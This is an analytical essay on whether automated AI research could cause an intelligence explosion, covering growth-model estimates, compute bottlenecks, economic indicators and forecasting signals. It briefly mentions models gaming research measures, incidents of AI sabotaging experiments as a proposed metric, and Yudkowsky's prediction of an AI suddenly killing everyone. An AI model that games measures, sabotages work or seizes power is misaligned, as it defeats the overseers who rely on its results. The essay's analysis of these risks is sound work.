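One can estimate *r* from history. If efficiency grew at a steady rate while the number of researchers rose, efficiency must have grown *r* times as fast as the number of researchers. For example, if efficiency doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, *r* was 1.5. Eth and Davidson compared the same two trends in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025).

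Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the third excludes a loop that fades.

Averaging the three subfields gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But with *β* at 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 31 months if *r* were 1.2 and nine months if it were 1.9.

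A *λ* of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when one would expect less than twice as fast because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If *λ* is 1 and the ratio *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years instead of one and a half.

The data have more serious weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. Progress also depends on people in neighbouring fields, and if their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate is inaccurate. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the apparent gains from better ideas may have come from more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a lot at large scale but only a little at small scale. With a fixed stock of chips, *r*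 would therefore be lower than the historical data suggest.

Correcting other problems could raise the estimate. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run. They also treat better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, even though a huge number of mediocre scientists may be unable to replace one brilliant one. Economists have tested such models on industries that grow by a few percent a year, so applying them to an explosion means extrapolating far beyond those growth rates.

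### Four frictions

The equation leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually caps progress, no matter how much labour there is. Suppose labour and experiments start out equally important and compute for experiments stays fixed. Even unlimited labour could then at most double research output if the elasticity is 0.5, multiply it by about five if it is 0.7, and multiply it by 512 if it is 0.9.

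Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the baseline version, labour can replace compute fairly easily. The other version assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, and there the data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit, because they reduce the compute that experiments need but also raise the scale that experiments have to match.

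Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, which supports the baseline version, but some ideas only prove useful at full scale. Tom Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than in other industries. He thinks there is a good chance that compute would not slow an explosion until its late stages. An elasticity near 0.9 would fit that view, since progress could speed up a lot before approaching a 512-fold cap. The available data, from four companies over eleven years, are too limited to show whether the elasticity is closer to 0.9 or 0.7.

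Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text for training to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Trial-and-error training already gets around this shortage in mathematics and programming. It may also suit AI research, because an agent can change training code and measure the result. It is less suited to biology, where experiments are slow and noisy.

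Patel and a Princeton student studied training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). This does not necessarily support the sceptics, because most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text. AI researchers do that work, so AI could take it over. The study covered public datasets for the first stage of training, so it does not show whether later stages depend more on human experts.

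A critic, Cindy Wu, objects that much of the work is turning vague goals into measures a model can't game. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. This answers only part of the objection, because a model can improve at every task with a clear score and still choose poor research projects. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat this as a separate way for the loop to stall, in which AI becomes good at a narrow kind of optimization but not at the other improvements AI research needs.

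Tasks that resist automation limit how much AI can speed up research. If people still do 10% of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, and if they do 5%, the limit is twenty times. These tasks need not prevent an explosion if the share of work left to people shrinks quickly enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, derives a general condition for this using a model where advances in one sector also help research in others. In this model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. But there are no data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

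More agents may not make up for a skill that all of them lack. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Ramez Naam doubts that running many agents in parallel would bring dramatic gains. Chan and colleagues also accept that researchers must solve some problems in sequence.

Chan and colleagues project that the first three doublings of software quality would take about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, so the third would take less time than a three-month training run. One run can include new ideas from several doublings, but the resulting model can't help with research until the run ends. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, though nobody knows how far that can go.

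In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time needed to go around the loop quickly approaches zero. That makes the most extreme scenarios less likely than the economic models imply. An explosion that brings years of progress in months is still possible, because Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

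### How strong is the loop today?

*r* describes research without people, so we can't use it to tell whether today's partly automated research already sustains its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues propose a condition for this case. They measure the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying the effect of better algorithms on capability by the effect of capability on the search for algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if this product outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

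They measure capability with the ECI and estimate that each extra point must make AI R&D at least 15% more productive for a speed-up to sustain itself. Since coding agents appeared, the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Productivity doubles every five points at 15% and every eight points at 9%. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but has been getting stronger. Chan and colleagues cited this paper when they wrote that productivity gains were approaching the threshold, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

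Naam was much more sceptical in September. He estimated the strength of the loop and wrote that it "would need to be roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself", though he expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology has. His chart links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures imply that doubling the loop's strength would be more than enough.

These estimates differ largely because they rest on different beliefs about today's AI. Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports of their own uplift, whereas Naam relies on OpenAI's internal data, which show that AI can automate only short pieces of research. Suppose the ECI rose by 16 points over the period. If AI made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated in March, productivity rose 9% per point. If the true figure was 1.6 times, as Ryan Greenblatt thought, productivity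 rose only 3% per point, a fifth of what the loop needs. So the lower uplift estimate alone would move the economists' result near the optimistic end of Naam's range.

OpenAI's data may also understate the feedback loop. An agent that can't finish a research project alone may still save a researcher hours on parts of it, and that saved time contributes to the loop. The data would be decisive only if AI sped up research solely by completing whole tasks.

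*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes Naam's other arguments. Naam argues that AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability should speed up research by less, and further acceleration will take exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. This last argument has held up least well, because METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared six weeks later.

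The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with Naam about diminishing returns. Smith reports that they found AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had required more research spending than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. In the growth model, however, ideas getting harder to find only means that *β* is above zero, and an explosion is still possible if *λ* is larger than *β*. Ho and Whitfill's estimates already include a *β* of about 1, which is a steep increase in difficulty.

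### Does the choice of axis matter?

Naam also argues that impressive gains on AI metrics bring sharply diminishing returns. Whether they do depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Suppose every doubling of a model's time horizon makes researchers 10% more productive. Going from one hour to two then raises productivity as much as going from 20 to 40, so returns shrink quickly when plotted against hours but not when plotted against doublings. Lewis raised the same problem about the vertical axis of progress curves.

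The problem of choosing a capability scale largely disappears for the loop as a whole. If a different scale makes the effect of better algorithms on capability look half as large, it also makes the effect of capability on research look twice as large, and the product of the two stays the same. The objection is therefore serious for estimates that cover only half of the loop or measure the two halves on different scales, but much weaker for estimates that use one scale throughout. Even then, the ECI and the time horizon are both imperfect scales, and an error in only one half does not cancel out.

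### The case that the loop could soon be strong enough

Naam's estimate and the 9% figure both describe the current loop, while Chan and colleagues focus mainly on what happens after full automation. They point out that METR's time horizons would reach projects of several months by mid-2028 if they keep growing at the rate seen since 2024. None of the four frictions seems certain to stop the loop, although Chan and colleagues have only indirect evidence on hard-to-automate tasks and none on the effect of long training runs.

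Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) take a similar position in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a METR note with the same title as the paper they co-wrote. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They write that "we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Their paper finds that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration today, which does not contradict the note because the loop's strength is changing. They also call their estimates "very loose".

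A speed-up in AI research can sustain itself across the industry even if it would die away within each company alone. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes this feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, but each also gains 0.4 from the other's advances through published papers, shared software and people changing jobs. Their combined number is 1.1, so an improvement at either company can keep growing. Estimates based on a single company can miss the effect of these exchanges.

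### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains how AI could make discoveries on its own yet speed up research only briefly. It compares improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples faster and more cheaply than a person can, but it can't reach the high ones. Once the low apples are gone, running the robot for longer achieves almost nothing.

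If *h* is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share still on the tree is

*h* × e^(−*p* − *q*) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*p*)

where *p* and *q* measure the effort of people and robots, each multiplied by how quickly they find apples. The robot's effort appears only in the first term, which covers the low apples.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and agents can reach 40 of them. Each month people find 5% of whatever remains, and agents find half of the remaining improvements within their reach. In the first month the company finds 24 improvements instead of the five that people would have found alone. It finds 13 in the second month and seven in the third. In the fifth month it finds between three and four, slightly fewer than people alone would have found that month, because the agents have already found most of the improvements within their reach. Over the five months the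 company still finds 53 improvements, compared with 23 for people alone.

A better model can make improvements that the previous one couldn't, which sets off another burst of progress. People's discoveries also open up new improvements for the agents to make. Companies release models so often that the bursts would blur into a fairly smooth curve. A doubling of pace over a year could therefore come from several bursts, each of which would have faded without the next model.

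Some early evidence fits this picture. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the training code for a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by 11%. Karpathy confirmed that the gains were real but did not consider them groundbreaking. In the nanoGPT speedrun, two contributions from AI saved about 1.2% and 0.9% of the training time, whereas Muon, a training method invented by people, saved 21%. Cunningham and Shetty value an agent's work on such problems at about a week of professional labour in one passage and about a month in another.

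These examples are from spring 2026 or earlier, and agents have since become able to make harder discoveries. OpenAI's October result on matrix multiplication, for example, was hardly an easy one. It is less clear how much better agents have become at finding improvements to the first stage of training, where testing an idea at full scale is slow and expensive.

The model also allows for an explosion, because some of the low apples are improvements to the robots themselves. A robot that picks them can give its successor a longer reach. In terms of METR's measure, the loop sustains itself if doubling agents' time horizon lets them find enough improvements to give the next generation a horizon more than twice as long as theirs. That depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain, which nobody can count in advance.

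### What data would separate these views?

AI companies already have much of the data needed to narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also want to know how companies divide research spending among people, data, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures.

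Figures on spending would help show how much AI research depends on compute. They would help more if companies deliberately gave similar teams different amounts of compute for experiments and compared the results. If teams with many agents but little compute fell far behind, that would show that labour is a poor substitute for experiments. A second test could keep the same agents on one problem for months to see whether bursts of progress fade. If the apple-picking model is right, the agents should soon stop finding improvements and start again when a better AI model arrives.

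These tests are limited because people still do part of the research. Agents that soon run out of improvements now might keep finding them once they can handle every step, so a burst of progress that faded in 2026 would not rule out an explosion after full automation. A loop that already sustained itself would be more informative, since it would show that full automation isn't necessary.

The pace of progress alone will not distinguish between the views for some time. The next table uses the growth model to show how many times software quality has doubled since full automation, assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months and *β* is 1.

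| Months since full automation | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

After six months, software in the explosive case is only about 10% better than in the fading one, a difference too small to measure reliably. The early months are even more misleading in the apple-picking example, because the temporary burst starts with a fivefold jump in pace that the explosive case does not match until much later.

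Burtsev shows mathematically that a loop can cross the threshold without a sudden change in pace. More chips and staff can produce fast progress while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, and a loop that has just become strong enough may add very little at first. He therefore recommends measuring, over several development cycles, how much each gain in capability speeds up later research and how quickly further progress gets harder. If a cycle takes six months, three cycles take a year and a half, and with *r* at 1.5, software would have improved a thousandfold before the third cycle ended.

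## Would an intelligence explosion show up in the economy?

Economists usually take "singularity" to mean a sharp and lasting rise in economic growth. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021) is the main attempt to test for one. Nordhaus worked out which trends would appear in ordinary statistics before a singularity, and found that most of them were missing.

### Nordhaus's reasoning

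The tests depend on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, workers become the bottleneck, as experiments could in AI research. If it is above 1, businesses keep shifting work to machines, and a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital. In a standard model,

capital's income / labour's income = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)

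where *σ* is the elasticity and effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its quality.

The economist Robin Hanson describes one of Nordhaus's simulations in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*. The simulation keeps labour constant, improves capital by 10% a year and sets *σ* at 1.25, which makes the exponent 0.2. Every tenfold increase in effective capital then raises the ratio of capital income to labour income by 58%. If capital starts with 30% of income, its share rises to 52% after two such increases and 63% after three.

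If labour is constant, output's growth rate equals the growth rate of effective capital multiplied by capital's share of income. If effective capital grows by 10% a year, output grows by 3% when capital's share is 30% and by 6.3% when it is 63%. People also invest part of the extra output in more machines, so growth keeps rising even though technology improves no faster than before.

An intelligence explosion should show up in six economic trends. Productivity and wages should grow at an accelerating rate, capital should take nearly all income, capital goods should become very cheap, the stock of capital should grow relative to output, and information capital should make up most of that stock. According to Hanson, four of the six trends went in the wrong direction. A forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, reports that the other two were moving in the right direction, but slowly.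 Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year and would take roughly 100 years to approach 100%. Information capital would take more than 100 years to dominate the capital stock.

These dates assume that the trends keep their present pace, but people who believe in an intelligence explosion expect them to speed up. In the model above, capital's share rises from 47% to 90% after five tenfold increases in effective capital. That would take about 120 years if effective capital grew 10% a year, but five years if AI made it grow tenfold every year. Nordhaus's tests are therefore more useful for detecting whether growth has already begun to take off than for ruling out that it soon will. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* likewise concludes that economic considerations give no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century.

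### The same tests in late 2026

Nordhaus's paper had circulated since 2015, before language models mattered to the economy. The table compares his findings with recent American figures.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | It was falling | Output per hour up 2.4% in a year |
| Wage growth rises | It was falling | Real hourly pay up 0.7% in a year |
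| Capital takes nearly all income | About 100 years away | About 47% |
| Information capital dominates | More than 100 years away | Investment in computers growing at 37.4% a year, in software at 9.6% |
| Capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking | Business investment growing at 16.1% a year, output at 4.3% |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Slow decline, except for computers | AI chips dearer to rent than in spring |

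US productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The slowdown that Nordhaus found has ended, but growth has only returned to about its post-1947 average of 2.2%. These figures, and those on pay and income shares, come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December.

Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. A single quarter is weak evidence, partly because the figures get revised, and the bureau's preliminary estimate for this one was 3.6%. Economic growth is just as erratic. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports a rate of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth. Economic growth has averaged 3.1% since 1947, and Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites a running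 estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026.

A more striking figure is labour's share of income, which fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, leaving about 47% for capital. At Nordhaus's rate of half a percentage point a year, capital's share would still take over a century to reach 100%. Higher profit margins can also lower labour's share without AI, and companies have raised theirs. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7% in a year, and nobody has shown how much of that comes from AI.

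Slow wage growth counts against Nordhaus's version of the singularity, but not against every version. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (*σ*) of 1.25, wages grow 80% as fast as output per worker, even as labour's share of income shrinks. The more easily machines replace people, the less wages rise with output, and if AI were a perfect substitute for workers, higher output would not raise wages at all.

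### Building data centres and using AI

Building a data centre adds to gross domestic product (GDP) whether or not the centre later proves useful. Part of the third-quarter boom came from such construction. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the faster growth mainly to investment. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, adds that data centres displaced home building, which shrank at a rate of 3.3%.

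Even the construction boom adds less to GDP than the headlines suggest, because America imports much of the equipment. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on foreign chips, investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the $7 billion as imports, so GDP rises by only $3 billion. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026) reports that imports took about 2.6 percentage points off the quarter's growth rate, though not all of those imports were for AI. The economist James Hamilton also calls the net contribution of AI investment "more modest" in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

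Growth from using AI should appear as more output per hour in the businesses that use it. To add one percentage point to productivity growth, AI would have to save about 1% of all working hours in the first year and another 1% in the next. No official series isolates this effect. Productivity rose 5.0% over the year at nonfinancial corporations but fell 0.1% in manufacturing. AI that mainly helps office workers could produce this gap, but so could a surge in sales that companies handled without new hiring.

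Faster AI research is particularly hard to see in GDP. Statisticians value most in-house research by what it costs, since nobody sells it. If Anthropic's researchers made twice as many discoveries on the same budget, measured investment would barely change.

### What AI companies earn

Revenue figures arrive sooner than national statistics, and Todd considers them the hardest indicator to game because customers have to pay. He calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

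This looks like an acceleration, but it could also result from the faster-growing company making up more of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

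Todd wanted to see whether growth would slow once Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI. Growth had not slowed by the summer. The companies went from about $30 billion at the end of 2025 to $100 billion in July, a rate of eight- to elevenfold a year, depending on when in July they passed $100 billion.

More recent data on spending are mixed. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that customers paid for 79% more tokens, the fragments of text by which companies charge, than in October. But the average price fell by 39%, so spending rose by only 8%, after rising by 40% the month before. Over a year, monthly growth of 8% would multiply spending by 2.5 and monthly growth of 40% would multiply it by 57, so neither month is a sensible guide to the trend. Better AI can also reduce revenue growth if competition leads companies to pass the savings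 on to customers.

### What computing power costs

If an AI system can do a job worth $50 an hour, companies should be willing to pay nearly that much for the computing power it needs. They will bid up chip rents until they approach the value of the work, unless chips are so plentiful that some end up doing much less valuable work. Todd estimates that an H100, an older Nvidia chip, can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each could fully replace an office worker paid $50 an hour, the chip might rent for up to $500 an hour.

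In spring an H100 rented for about $2 an hour. Rents had normally fallen by around 30% a year as newer chips came out, but they had just risen by 30% in four months. By mid-October the price in actual transactions was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A rising price for an ageing chip suggests strong demand for AI. But $2.74 is about half a per cent of $500, so the market is nowhere near pricing chips as substitutes for office workers.

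The measurements are also rough. In the same month, providers advertised the H100 at a median of $3.53, 29% above the transaction price. That gap is about as large as the spring rise, so an analyst who switched from one measure to the other could mistake the gap for a boom. Newer chips cost more per hour because they do more work. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 in late November, but a given amount of computing does not necessarily cost more than it did on an H100.

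Rents also depend on how quickly factories deliver chips and whether data centres can get electricity. Better algorithms can raise rents by making each chip more useful, or lower them by reducing the number of chips needed for a given job. If the software became twice as efficient and customers wanted only 50% more work done, they would need 25% fewer chips, and rents would fall.

Share prices fell in the autumn while chip rents rose. The Nasdaq index dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, November 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, December 2026). Yet rents for the H100, H200 and B200 all rose in the last week of November.

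Chip rents and share prices can diverge because rents reflect how scarce chips are now, while share prices reflect the profits that investors expect over many years. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) attributed the fall in share prices to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and the politics of data centres. All of these could hurt shareholders even if AI research were speeding up. The fall is some evidence that investors do not expect an explosion to enrich today's AI companies soon, but it is little evidence of what is happening inside the laboratories. It could affect the laboratories later, since companies that struggle to borrow will buy fewer chips.

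### Would growth speed up first?

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, while the world economy normally grows by about 3%. A slow takeoff in this sense would therefore be unmistakable in economic data well before its fastest phase.

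Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Very powerful AI should therefore arrive before even more powerful AI, and it would already transform the economy. History mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts looked for doublings of output that were not preceded by a doubling that took at most four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC.

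A takeoff that counts as slow could still feel abrupt. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a hypothetical case in which AI can perfectly replace people and its output triples every year. The table shows this example with human output fixed at 1.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
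| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and would fully double if human output grew by just half a per cent a year. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's definition. But in year 1 AI adds only two percentage points to growth, which statisticians could easily mistake for an ordinary economic upswing.

Current AI revenue suggests that the world has not reached even year 0 of this example. World output is well over $100 trillion a year, so AI revenue of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of it, compared with about 1.2% in year 0. Reaching that share would take two to three years if AI revenue tripled every year, or a little over one year at the eightfold pace. AI's real contribution may be several times its revenue, because customers presumably get more value than they pay for, but that would shorten the time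 by only a year or two.

### Could an explosion finish before the statistics arrive?

An intelligence explosion could be over before official figures covering it came out. If one began on 1 October 2026 and packed three years of AI progress into three months, it would end by the close of December, but the first productivity figures for that quarter are due on 4 February 2027. Those figures would show little of it, because businesses need time to adopt new systems and statisticians would miss most of the gains in research.

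Some people expect no economic warning. In a debate with Christiano, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said that growth would stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He rejected the common description of a fast takeoff, in which growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000%, because he thought nobody would be alive to record it. Ordinary growth figures aren't evidence against his prediction, since it implies ordinary growth until the AI acts.

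Economic figures as ordinary as those of 2026 count heavily against the claim that AI is already transforming the economy. Someone might give that claim a 20% chance, and think such figures would be 5% likely if it were true and 95% likely if it were false. After seeing the figures, they should lower their estimate to about 1%. The figures are much weaker evidence against an explosion that began inside one laboratory this autumn, because they might still be 90% likely if that had happened. Someone who gave that a 20% chance should lower their estimate only to 19%.

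An intelligence explosion confined to software could still affect the market for chips. If an hour of computing suddenly produced far more valuable research, a company would want to rent every chip it could find, and rents could rise within weeks. Chip rents are therefore the economic indicator most likely to react to such an explosion. But a company could also move chips from serving customers to research without renting more, and its revenue might then fall just as its research sped up.

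Anyone who argues that an intelligence explosion could happen without showing up in economic statistics can't also cite strong growth as evidence of one. If growth would look much the same with or without an explosion in the laboratories, a quarter of 4.3% growth is no evidence that one has begun.

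## What do careful forecasters look for, and how far should each sign move them?

Careful forecasters define an intelligence explosion precisely enough to judge later whether it happened, and they say in advance what evidence would change their minds and by how much. Otherwise, people can count a quarter of strong economic growth as evidence of an explosion and still dismiss a weak quarter.

### Turning the claim into a question with an answer

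A pilot study from August 2025 shows how much work it takes to define faster AI progress precisely. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, which METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. METR measured progress by the growth in effective compute from an older model to a newer one. This is how many times more computing power the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer model with the algorithms of their day, given about three months to adapt. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

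The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If it had grown tenfold in each of those six years, for example, it would have to grow at least a millionfold in two years. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%.

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the acceleration doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, while a forecast of 8% scores 0.006 and 0.85 respectively.

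Even this definition leaves room for dispute. No single benchmark can compare models that far apart, so METR imagined a panel of experts judging their relative economic value, which someone would have to convene. Whether progress has accelerated threefold also depends on the baseline. METR later found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in those months was already 1.5 times as fast as from 2018 to 2024, a doubling would be a threefold acceleration over the older baseline, though it would still have to last two years to meet the definition.

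METR also asked how the estimates would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, from 20% to 20.5%. One person who went from 8% to 18% would be treating that result as about 2.5 times as likely when the acceleration is coming as when it isn't, though group medians are only a rough guide to how individuals would update. The experts may have expected the result anyway, in which case its absence should move them more than its arrival. Both groups thought that AI beating people at day-long research tasks would be weak evidence, because many already expected it by 2027.

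The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. A gap remained even when participants assumed a tenfold acceleration. These figures are only suggestive, because the survey had just 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude. But the survey does show that two people can agree on how fast AI is improving and still expect very different futures.

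### Five signs from the spring

In spring 2026 Todd asked whether Claude Mythos Preview marked the start of an acceleration, and named five indicators to watch over the next three months.

| What Todd wanted to know | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Does Mythos Preview reach a time horizon of about six hours at 80% success? | Unclear. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, beyond the range it could measure reliably |
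| Are the next one or two big models also above trend on the ECI? | Yes on Anthropic's own index, especially with unreleased models included |
| Does Anthropic's revenue keep growing about tenfold a year, or slow to OpenAI's three- to fourfold? | Combined revenue grew at an eight- to elevenfold rate until July, but customers' spending on AI models rose only 8% in November |
| Are there better estimates of uplift? | Partly. A randomized comparison found Claude Fable 5 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 on one task, but nobody worked without AI |
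| Do compute prices keep rising? | Yes. An H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour in spring and $2.74 in mid-October |

These results favour an acceleration, mainly because of the second row. Todd had thought Mythos Preview was probably a fluke, a case of Anthropic catching up, or the product of an unusually large training run, since the model cost about five times as much to use. Later models also beat the trend, which makes a fluke less likely. METR is confident that training compute does not explain the faster progress, though Anthropic may still have been catching up.

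The second indicator was harder to interpret than it looks. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch's index, whereas Anthropic's version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. One of Todd's readers pointed out that both results came from Anthropic's scores, which someone had converted to Epoch's scale. The disagreement was therefore between two analyses of the same data.

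Todd chose the indicators in spring, so he could not pick the most dramatic-looking numbers in December. But only the first indicator had a threshold. "Above trend" and "keep rising" leave a lot to the scorer's judgment, and much of the useful evidence arrived after the three months ended.

An expected sign can also fail to appear. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes. At that year's doubling time of about 135 days, reaching eight hours would take about eight more months. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but not much more.

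### What companies could count

Todd had to rely on public information. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 measures that would show more, most of which only the companies can collect. The measures range from tests of research skill to a count of incidents in which AI sabotages real experiments. Researcher headcount, how compute is divided and compute's share of spending are probably the most informative, because they come from company records rather than people's opinions of their own productivity.

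If a company gets its research done with far fewer people, AI has presumably taken over much of the work. But a shrinking staff alone could mean that the company lost funding. A growing staff is weak evidence against an explosion, because partial automation can make each researcher more valuable, so a company may keep hiring until AI can do nearly everything.

A company can use its computing power to train models, serve customers or run its own research agents. If the agents' use grows much faster than the customers', the company is probably automating its research rather than just growing. More efficient software can hide this automation. For example, if agents use 20% of a company's chips and then do twice as much work with software that is three times as efficient, their share falls to about 13%.

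There are reasons to expect companies to make this shift. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. One researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Others thought companies would need the revenue from releasing their best models. If companies do keep such models internal, public benchmarks and revenue will understate their progress, but how they divide their compute should reveal it.

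Compute's share of research spending should rise as machines take over work from people, but it also rises when chips become more expensive. If a company spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else, compute's share is 75%. If chip prices then go up by half and nothing else changes, the share becomes 82%.

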